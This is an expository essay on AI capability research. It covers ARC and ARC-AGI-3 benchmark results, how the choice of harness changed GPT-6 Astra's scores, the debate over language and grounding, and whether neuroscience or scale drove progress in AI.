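The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition score was 53.5%, achieved with test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights on each puzzle's examples before it answers. At the end of that year, a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88% on a different set of puzzles.

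That score did not guarantee success on ARC-AGI-2, which used the same format. The released o3 scored only 3.0% on it in May 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%.

Better reasoning probably explains much of this rise, but the Foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles also helped. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful solutions. After millions of these, few private puzzles are unlike any the model has trained on. As evidence, the Foundation quotes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta". Those are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC. This shows that the model had been trained on ARC material, but not how much that raised its score.

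### Intended concepts or shortcuts?

Beger and colleagues asked models to solve puzzles and state the rules behind their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". With text input and programming tools, o3 got 76% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept. For people the figure was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify another 19% of people's rules.

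Models mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often than people did, and objects less often. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule worked on the examples but failed on the test grid.

The comparison is not quite fair, because people saw pictures and the models read digits. People who had to read digits might take similar shortcuts. When o3 received pictures, it got only 29% of the grids right even with tools, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so its grid score understated how well it had grasped the concept.

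In a small follow-up, the researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". The underlying puzzles stayed the same, but GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Part of its skill evidently depended on the familiar digits. It still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without them, so memorised number patterns cannot fully explain its performance.

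Another way to test whether a model has a concept is to have it use the concept in different tasks. A person who has understood "take the middle cell" can also make up a new example or spot a wrong one. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested models on five such tasks for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The model had to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent an example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in their normal form. Each of the five models in the study passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

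Part of this drop is expected because a model that passes each job 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes all five only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. The researchers checked for this with 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every job. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different jobs once each, and in 20.2% when given the same job five times. Most of these failures therefore look like general unreliability, and only a small part comes from being unable to use a known rule in a new way.

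The models did much worse on 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, and none passed all five jobs on more than 8% of them. That supports the suspicion that familiarity helps on the public puzzles, but most models ran with little reasoning effort. The researchers also had no proper human baseline. They kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the right output grid, but they didn't check the other jobs this way.

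In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently models solve a single task, using 1,600 new puzzles on the ConceptARC themes, each with three examples and ten test grids. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the best of eight models with publicly available weights, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Small slips could account for some of this gap, since a model that inferred every rule correctly but made a slip on 10% of grids would get all ten right in only 35% of puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B did best on finding the centre (83% of grids) and worst on counting (33%) and on telling same from different (36%).

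The researchers also compared the model's internal states on sets of three puzzles, two that share an operation, such as recolouring objects, and a third that uses a different one, such as moving them. If the states were unrelated to the operation, the two matching puzzles would be closer to each other than to the third about half the time. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, they were closer 73% of the time, and the figure hardly fell when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. For puzzles that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside", it was 64.5%. The model thus seems to group puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by the relation that selects them. The researchers have not tested whether it uses this grouping to find its answers.

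A small network with 18 million weights, trained only on these puzzles, got 18% of the test grids right when it had three examples of each puzzle. With 24 examples it got 77% right, which was better than any of the large models did with three. It could learn most of the rules, but it needed many more examples than a person would.

In these studies, models up to early 2026 formed abstractions that applied to grids they had never seen, but the abstractions were less reliable than people's and often depended on details of the format. Researchers have mostly given newer, stronger models a different test.

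### Learning a new game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Hassabis's example, since the agent has to learn a new game. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a handful of actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Each game begins with an easy level, and later levels combine what the agent learned earlier, so the benchmark also tests the combination of parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about.

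The score rewards learning with few moves. If a person needs h moves for a level and the AI needs a, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h comes from the middle of the range of people who finished the level. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the person gets (1/2)², or 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5, so an agent that finishes only the first three can get at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

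*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only moves in the game affect a system's score, so the system can do as much computation as it likes between moves. It can therefore test ideas against its own model of the game, in a planning loop of predicting, evaluating and choosing.

The Foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of ten testers finished each one. An average tester would score much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average at about 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

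AI systems began far below that. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a specialised network trained by reinforcement learning got the best score, 12.58%, on an early preview with different games. When the full test came out in March 2026, the best general model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. An agent that finished every level at that pace would still score 4%, so Opus 4.6 must have left most levels unfinished. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

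### What the gap between harnesses shows

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games with a different harness. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing context. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each reasoning setting.

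| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large gain from the model itself.

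OpenAI had found the likely cause in July, when it investigated Sol's low scores. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in making its models look good, but ARC Prize ran the later Astra tests itself and found the same kind of gap.

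Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses. The adapter's features are general and contain no advice about the games, so they cannot have supplied the concepts. Astra can probably work out how a new game behaves, but loses part of what it has learned when it has to rely on its own notes. If so, the gap is mainly due to memory. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation had already listed memory among the abilities the new test would require.

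A harness can also contribute knowledge. In early tests, researchers who had seen a few of the public games wrote harnesses with strategies for playing them. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, where its writers had supplied part of the understanding, but left the score at 0% on another game.

The right score for Astra depends on the question. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it, since deciding what to write down is a useful ability. The adapter is better for testing whether a model can form concepts of a new game, because it is closer to how the human testers played, who did not have to forget their reasoning after every move.

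Under those conditions Astra learned efficiently. At maximum effort it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes from the Standard harness may show how. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan that applies a few operations to numbered parts of a mechanism. Astra made up this shorthand for the game, and it resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's picture of symbols with slots. However, the notes are text and do not show whether the network uses anything similar internally.

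Researchers disagree about what held earlier models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes performance on ARC-AGI-3 to perception, meaning how well a system turns a grid of numbers into shapes and objects, rather than to planning. The Foundation concluded from the 97.1% result that perception was not the limit, because Opus 4.6 could play once it had a good strategy. But success in one game doesn't rule out trouble with perception in others, and Opus 4.6 failed in the second game even with help.

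ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite goal. Real situations often have none of these features. Still, Hassabis once said no machine could apply useful ideas from elsewhere to an unfamiliar game, and Astra can do much of this. The test does not measure whether Astra also learns things from a game that it could use in later ones, because its notes last only until the game ends. A fuller version of his example would give a system 20 unfamiliar games in a row and check whether it learned the last one faster than the first.

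## What did it show that language came before the other faculties?

GPT-6 Astra learns an unfamiliar game partly by writing notes to itself. In 2016 DeepMind planned the opposite order, starting with an agent that sees, moves and remembers and working towards one that can talk.

### Where researchers expected language to come

DeepMind's first business plan called the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" influential but mistaken, according to *The Infinity Machine*, an excerpt in UX Magazine from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis. He thought language was a system of symbols that could not make a machine intelligent by itself, and that the machine would also need to experience the world, either as a robot or inside a game-like simulation.

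In his Oxford talk, *Strachey Lecture* (2016), Hassabis called grounded cognition the second big commitment that DeepMind made at its founding, after reinforcement learning. People who hold this view often build robots, but Hassabis chose games because they provide unlimited training data and a score. He insisted that the agent receive only what its own senses could pick up.

Cognitive scientists had a similar order in mind. Lake and colleagues wrote in 2016 that machines lagged "strikingly" behind people in language. They thought infants' early grasp of objects and people supplies the building blocks of meaning. They still wanted language at the core of the full project, because it lets people learn new concepts quickly by relating them to old ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks inferred much the same order from evolution.

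In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would match people at various tasks. The median estimate was under six years for matching a shop worker at folding laundry and about ten years for writing a high-school essay. ChatGPT was writing passable essays by the end of 2022, when folding laundry was still a research problem for robots.

Not everyone ranked language last. The *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), from the American defence research agency DARPA, proposed two routes to common sense. One system would learn from experience like a child, beginning with objects, agents and places. The other would learn by reading the web, like a research librarian.

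Researchers also disagreed about how much of intelligence does not depend on language. On a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) in October 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said he had once asked the psychologist Steven Pinker whether completely understanding the rat would take science more than halfway or less than halfway to understanding human intelligence. Hinton thought most biologists would say most of the way, but Pinker said much less than halfway.

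### What surprised Hassabis

OpenAI's GPT-3, trained only on text, wrote fluent paragraphs on most subjects in 2020. Some other abilities had arrived earlier in narrow forms, such as recognising objects in photographs and planning moves in Go, but language was the first to work across nearly every subject. Memory for events and understanding of the physical world lagged behind. On the CBMM panel, Hassabis said that AI systems still needed better planning, factual accuracy and episodic memory.

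He also said that five years earlier he would have asked how a system could form abstract concepts, "including eventually symbolic knowledge like language", and might have looked for the answer in robots or simulations. It turned out, he said, that "there is this other way to do it."

He told Dwarkesh Patel in a podcast interview that he had thought concepts might need another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps one closer to how the brain works. He still thought so for neat, explicit concepts, but said language models had clearly picked up some concepts implicitly. He was also surprised that the models had some grasp of the world without having seen it.

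Hassabis told Mallaby that he had also misjudged the variety of human life. He would once have guessed that describing all possible human behaviour takes about 10⁵⁰ bits of information. He now puts the number of possible human experiences at around 10¹³, because the internet's roughly 14 trillion words seem to capture most of them. The argument is loose, because the number of words doesn't measure the number of experiences, and a model that generalises can handle cases nobody has written about. But the result does show that this much text was enough, which nobody could have known beforehand.

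It is also far more text than anyone needs to learn a language. By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so 14 trillion is at least 140,000 times as many. The models therefore learned language early by using more text than any child could take in.

### Text as a record of the other faculties

One reading of this history is that AI didn't need the other faculties before language, because the people who wrote the text it learned from had already used them. A recipe records a plan, such as chopping the onions before the pan gets hot. A witness statement records someone's memory of an event, and a textbook records concepts that took centuries to work out.

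A network that predicts text has to pick up some of this knowledge. Take the sentence "She left the ice cream in the car at noon in July, and when she came back at four it had ...". Grammar allows "melted", "frozen" and "escaped". To give "melted" the highest probability, the network needs something that works like knowledge of heat, or at least of what people write about ice cream in hot cars.

Hassabis compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution. Without those fuels, engineers would have had to go straight to nuclear or solar power. AI researchers similarly found a vast store of knowledge that people had written down for other reasons. On this view, language came first because that text was available, and its early arrival is little evidence of how hard it is compared with memory or imagination.

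The comparison also suggests that the method would fall short where knowledge is never written down. Hassabis used to ask himself how much he would know if he had read all of Wikipedia. He decided that he would know quite a lot, but doubted that he would understand what it is like to lift a glass, because he would never have lifted anything.

### The grounding argument

The opposite reading is that the models have the form of language without understanding it. The usual support for this is the grounding argument, according to which a symbol means something to a system only if the system can connect the symbol to what it stands for.

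In the classic version, which the psychologist Stevan Harnad gave in 1990, someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more Chinese words, never to the things they refer to. Harnad proposed tying some basic symbols to perception and building the others from them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and will then recognise a zebra on sight.

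Hassabis saw the problem in the AI systems of the 1990s. He told Mallaby that a database could contain the statement that a dog has legs, but the system could not match the word "legs" to the pixels showing them.

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and starts answering in place of one of them. It does well at small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. *Large Language Models* (2023) lists this contrast between form and meaning with several similar ones in the debate.

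The bear example has not held up as a prediction about behaviour. Modern models give sensible advice about bears because, unlike the octopus, they were trained on a great deal of text about them. Bender and Koller's deeper claim is about meaning, which they define as a relation between words and something outside language, and good advice doesn't show whether a model has that relation.

### What models recover from text alone

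Text-only models lack part of the link between words and the world, but they still capture some of how people see colours. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how such models represent colour words with a standard chart of how people see colours. Words for similar colours tended to be close together in the models too, more reliably for warm colours than cool ones.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) looked for geography in Llama 2, a model that Meta trained on text. They fed it the names of tens of thousands of places and recorded the list of numbers h that the network produced for each. They then fitted a simple formula,

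latitude = w · h + b

and another for longitude, using some of the places, and tested both on the rest. For the largest model, the formulas accounted for about 90% of the variation in the true coordinates. The network had something like a map in it, although no one had shown it one.

Such a map does not show how it lines up with the real world. Suppose a text gives only the distances between three towns: 3 km from A to B, 4 km from B to C, and 5 km from A to C. Only one triangle has these sides, so a reader can draw it. But the reader can also turn or flip the drawing without changing any distance, so the text does not determine which way is north. The reader can work that out by learning where the three towns really are. If the drawing had 10,000 towns, knowing the locations of those three would be enough to place the rest.

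Gurnee and Tegmark supplied this last step themselves when they fitted the formula to known coordinates. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could do it from a few examples. They showed GPT-3 how some colour names matched numerical colour codes, or how some direction words matched positions in a small grid. The largest version could often extend the pattern to words that weren't in the examples. It could do this even when the researchers rotated all the directions, but did much worse when they assigned the words at random. So it was using the relations between the words, and a few examples linking words to colours or positions were enough for it to place the rest.

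This weakens the grounding argument a good deal. Harnad was right that links to the world must come from somewhere, but a system with a good map may need only a few, and it can acquire them after it learns language.

Hassabis has suggested that some links come from the people who rate a model's answers. They live in the world, so their ratings give the model a little information about it, though at "very low bandwidth", as he said in McDowell's Stanford recording. This may help, but it cannot be the main explanation, because Abdou and colleagues found the colour structure in models that had never had this kind of training.

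Training on images links words to things more directly, because pictures of legs appear with the word "legs". Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of some 4,400 words with people's. The ratings were close on qualities such as how pleasant a thing is, less close on how it looks or smells, and least close on what people do with it using their hands, feet or mouth. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual qualities. Hassabis's example of the glass would suggest the same pattern, with its weight in the hand being the hardest quality for a model to learn.

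Pietro Perona, a computer-vision researcher at Caltech, raised a different worry on the CBMM panel, about causation. He said that prediction needs only correlations, but changing the world requires knowing what causes what, which takes experiments to find out. No machine, he said, could design experiments nearly as well as even "a lousy biologist". Astra's success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that this limit won't last, although experimenting in a game is much simpler than a biologist's work, and a failed move has only minor consequences.

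### Language and thought in the brain

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language and thought are separate abilities in people, and that language serves mainly for communication. If they were one ability, any system fluent in language would also have to be able to think.

Some of their evidence comes from brain scans. Researchers have a volunteer read ordinary sentences and lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, make up that person's language network. The volunteer then does other tasks. The network responds strongly to speech, writing and sign language, but hardly at all to mental arithmetic, working memory tests or music. Reading computer code mainly engages a different set of areas, which people also use for other demanding problems. An LLM, by contrast, learns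 code and prose with the same procedure and the same weights.

Patients provide stronger evidence than scans, which can't show that a brain area is unnecessary. People with severe aphasia have lost much of their language, usually after a stroke. *Large Language Models* notes that some can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what other people are thinking. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who could no longer use grammar to tell who did what to whom in a sentence like "The boy chased the girl". They could still handle similar structure in arithmetic, telling 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solving sums with brackets.

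The reverse also occurs. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, often speak fluently but have serious difficulty with reasoning, especially about space.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that two abilities can use separate machinery in an adult without having developed separately. Varley's patients had used language for decades before they lost it. Research in Nicaragua supports the objection. Deaf children there began creating a new sign language in the late 1970s, and its first users had few signs for thinking and believing. When tested as adults, they were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that these first users improved after learning more signs for thinking and believing.

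The patients show that a mature mind can reason without much language, but that mind may still have needed language to develop as it did.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, applied this separation to AI by distinguishing formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as putting "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". Functional competence is using language to get something done, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation, and a sense of what other people mean. They judged LLMs surprisingly good at formal competence but "spotty" at functional competence, where success often required special training or outside tools.

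This was a fair description of the models of early 2023. The scores out of ten that Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) show what changed.

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning improved the most, so "good at language but not at thought" no longer describes the leading models. But their functional competence is still uneven. Memory did not improve at all, and even in 2026, models that solved an ARC puzzle often failed when asked to use its rule in another way.

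The way models improved fits the distinction better than their scores do. Models learned grammar by predicting text, with almost no extra work from developers, but reliable reasoning took more. Developers added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and gave models tools for running code, which is close to the special training and outside tools that Mahowald and colleagues had described.

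Reasoning models also differ from people in how much they depend on words. Varley's patients could calculate without grammar, but models can solve only short problems without writing anything before they answer. Part of the benefit of writing may have little to do with language, because every word gives the network another pass through its layers. A network with 100 layers has 100 steps if it answers at once. If it writes 1,000 words first, each word can build on the last, and the chain can be up to 100,000 steps long. A patient doing sums on paper can also store intermediate results without using sentences.

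*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looked for the separation inside the network. For each of ten tasks, the researchers found the smallest set of connections that could do it, and compared these sets across five models. The sets for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, as one would expect if the two were separate. But the sets for different formal tasks also overlapped little with each other, so there was no single language network like the one in the brain. The connections for one formal task could partly perform another, which was some sign of shared machinery.

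Inducing an artificial version of aphasia in an AI would be a more direct test. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues have done part of this test. They identified the units in LLMs that respond most strongly to sentences compared with made-up words, and found that switching these off damaged the models' language far more than switching off the same number of random units. Researchers would still have to show that the damaged model can reason, which is difficult when it receives its problems as text. Varley could show her patients numbers and pictures instead.

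### What the reversal means for forecasts

Forecasts that put the faculties in a fixed order usually take that order from child development or evolution. A child has to learn what words mean through its own perception and memory, so those come first. Language models relied instead on the perception and memory of the people who wrote their training text. Language still depended on the other faculties, but the model did not need to have them itself.

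For any faculty still missing, it therefore makes sense to ask whether people have left a record a machine could learn from, or whether there is an easy way to check the machine's attempts. Mathematics and programming have both, and AI advanced quickly in them. There is hardly any record of how a glass feels in the hand, or of what an employee learns over ten years in a job, which may be part of why touch and continual learning lag.

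This explanation comes after the fact, and plentiful data is not enough on its own. The internet is full of video, yet objects still vanish from Genie 4's simulated worlds. Some faculties may also need a new method, and we can't tell which ones from the history of language in AI.

Language came before the other faculties, so the expected order gives poor warning of new abilities. Someone who in 2016 expected machines to talk only after they could do everything a rat does would not have been expecting ChatGPT when it appeared, because machines still couldn't do everything a rat does.

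## Did brain-inspired design produce the progress, or did scale?

LLMs learned to write from trillions of words, using enormous amounts of computing power, which suggests that scale produced the progress. But Hassabis and colleagues trace both deep learning and reinforcement learning to neuroscience, and they list many later components that they think it inspired. Both views can be right if neuroscience inspired some of the components and scale made them powerful.

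### A test for crediting neuroscience

A component is brain-inspired only if a finding about brains or behaviour caused its design, meaning that the designers knew of the finding and took an algorithm or structure from it. It does not count if engineers reached a similar solution independently, or if someone cited the finding afterwards to explain an existing design.

A finding about the brain can't have inspired a design that came before it, so dates settle some cases. In others, the best evidence is the reason the designers gave at the time, though even that can mislead. One such case is dropout, a training method that switches off a random selection of units for each training example. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to the random firing of neurons, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of its inventors, gave a similar account on the CBMM panel in 2023. A 2014 paper by Nitish Srivastava, Hinton and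 colleagues instead motivates dropout with a theory about sexual reproduction, in which genes have to work well with random partners, although both accounts may be true.

Convolutional networks have the clearest biological origin. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network whose alternating layers copied the filtering and pooling cells that Hubel and Wiesel had described. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten postcodes. It had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights, because it applied the same small filters all over the image. Their reason for this was an engineering one, since a network with fewer weights to learn needs fewer examples. They trained the network with backpropagation, which did not come from observations of the brain.

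The evidence that neuroscience inspired experience replay is much weaker than Hassabis and colleagues suggest when they write that theories of memory "directly inspired" it. Long-Ji Lin, who introduced the method in 1992, wanted to avoid wasting experience that had taken a robot time to gather or had damaged it. The best-known recordings of place cells replaying a route during sleep date from 1994. In its 2013 paper on DQN, DeepMind credited Lin and gave engineering reasons for using replay. It did not call replay "biologically inspired" until the 2015 version in *Nature*. Neuroscientists on the DeepMind team may have had the hippocampus in mind all along, but Lin had already published the method.

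One form of attention, in a 2014 DeepMind network, imitated human eye movements by processing an image in a series of glimpses. The form used in LLMs came from work on translation. Early neural translators encoded a whole sentence as one list of numbers, which lost detail in long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues let the network refer back to the original words. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau recalled thinking of school translation exercises, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. Yoshua Bengio added the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper. When Ashish Vaswani and colleagues built the Transformer around this operation in 2017, they argued that it trained faster on parallel hardware and linked distant words in fewer steps.

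| Component | Where the designers got it | Role of findings about brains or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Layout from the visual cortex; shared weights and backpropagation from engineering | Cause of the layout |
| Temporal-difference learning | A 1981 model of animal conditioning by Sutton and Barto; Sutton also credited a 1959 draughts program | Behaviour was a cause; the dopamine evidence came later |
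| Experience replay | Lin's wish to reuse costly experience | Resemblance, later cited as inspiration |
| Attention and the Transformer | A bottleneck in translation, then faster training | Loose resemblance, partly introspection |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Stable connections in mice, with a formula from Bayesian statistics | Cause, by the designers' own account |

The components most closely based on the brain are not the ones that matter most to LLMs. Elastic weight consolidation clearly draws on neuroscience, but no leading language model is known to depend on it. The Transformer, which nearly all leading models use, has hardly any connection to neuroscience. Reinforcement learning is the main exception, because developers rely on it in post-training.

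The test may still understate the brain's influence. Hinton told the panel that the idea of large networks of simple units that learn by changing their connections is not very plausible at first sight, and that people explored it only because of neuroscience. For decades neural networks performed worse than rival methods, and the brain was a good reason to keep working on them.

### The Bitter Lesson

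The best-known argument for scale is Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power win by a large margin. According to Sutton, researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first. Progress then leveled off, and simpler methods overtook those programs once computing power became cheap enough. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can make use of any amount of computation.

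In chess, specialists tried to capture how strong players understand a position, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation. In vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with deep networks.

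Sutton's essay simplifies the history. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, also judged positions by thousands of features that its designers had chosen with help from grandmasters. AlphaGo first learned from human games. But its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Human knowledge was useful for a while in both chess and Go, as Sutton's pattern predicts.

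Sutton's advice conflicts most directly with Lake and colleagues' list, which starts from what infants know. He wants designers to build in only methods that can discover things like space, objects and multiple agents, not knowledge of the things themselves, because the outside world is endlessly complex.

This objection is weaker against copying the brain's learning algorithms, because they are general methods. Sutton himself developed temporal-difference learning partly from research on animals. He also notes that modern vision networks still use convolution. Engineers took that idea from the visual cortex, and it was one of the few built-in assumptions that had survived in 2019.

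Later work showed that vision networks don't even need the convolutional structure borrowed from the brain. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied an almost unmodified Transformer to images. When they trained it on 1.3 million pictures, it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With about 300 million pictures it did better, having learned from data what the other networks had built in. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found that convolutional networks could match such Transformers when both used a similar amount of computation. The borrowed structure helped when data were scarce but made little difference at large scale.

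Better algorithms have mattered a good deal for language models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that these improvements had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model needs only 1/64 as much computation after four years to perform equally well. The researchers still found that growth in computing power had contributed more. Their estimate covers every kind of algorithmic improvement, and judging by the published reasons, most of the improvements in LLMs came from engineers trying things out.

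### The case that animals still have more to teach

In 2023 Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues, including LeCun and Bengio, called for more work on "NeuroAI", research that draws on both neuroscience and AI. They argued that AI had become good at distinctively human skills, such as language and chess, but remained far behind animals at dealing with the physical world. They proposed an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal has to match the living one. For example, an artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees.

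The reason for starting with animals is that nervous systems have much in common across species. If most of human intelligence consists of skills that a squirrel also needs, an AI with those skills would have a good base for the rest. Language models upset this order by learning language first, but the argument for bodies partly survives, because a model that writes well about squirrels still can't control a squirrel's body.

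Their other argument is about energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 175 kilowatt-hours a year. Training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 5,700 years. The comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because a company trains a model once and millions of people can use it. Still, the brain's efficiency is worth studying for robots, because they have to carry their own power supply.

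It is less clear that neuroscience will close the gap. Much of the recent progress in legged robots came from reinforcement learning in simulators, where thousands of virtual robots train in parallel. This is closer to Sutton's approach than to Zador's, although the simulator provides a substitute for the experience that the NeuroAI group thought machines lacked.

### Do artificial navigators grow grid cells?

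A network might also arrive at the brain's solution because the task requires it. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind and University College London, including Hassabis, reported such a case with grid cells, neurons that fire in a hexagonal pattern.

Researchers trained a network in path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Someone who walks three metres east and four metres north can work out that the starting point is five metres away in a straight line. From the speed and turns of a simulated rat, the network learned to predict the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal the direction of the head. About a quarter of the 512 units in one of its layers developed grid-like firing patterns. The researchers then put this network into an agent that had to reach goals in virtual mazes. The agent took short cuts through newly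 opened doors and outperformed agents without grid-like units.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged the first part of this result in 2022. They trained thousands of networks in path integration with different settings. Most learned to track position well, but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended heavily on how the researchers encoded the place cells the network had to predict. Grids appeared when each simulated cell was active at one spot and suppressed in a ring around it, but not with several simpler encodings. A width that the researchers set by hand also determined the grid's spacing.

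Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built similar networks, replied that their mathematical theory predicts when grids should appear and when they should not, so failures under other conditions do not count against it. That is a fair defence, but it also means that learning to navigate is not enough to produce grid cells. And since the training targets imitated brain cells, the 2018 network did not discover the brain's code independently. The network's short cuts were real, but the experiment is weak evidence that brain-like structure will appear whenever a machine has to do what a brain does.

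### A workspace that nobody designed

Language models provide stronger evidence that structure can emerge without a designer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's models with global workspace theory, an influential theory of the human mind. According to the theory, most of the brain's processing happens in specialised systems that work in parallel and outside awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many systems can read it. A person can then talk about that information and reason with it.

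To look for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers needed to find the internal states that the model could put into words. At each layer, the network represents its current state as a long list of numbers, h. They measured how a small change to this list would affect the final layer, both at the same word and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

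where ℓ is the layer and t and t′ are positions in the text. Multiplying h by J_ℓ and then applying the network's normal output step gives a ranking of words that the state tends to make the model produce sooner or later. The averaging filters out effects that occur in only one context. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

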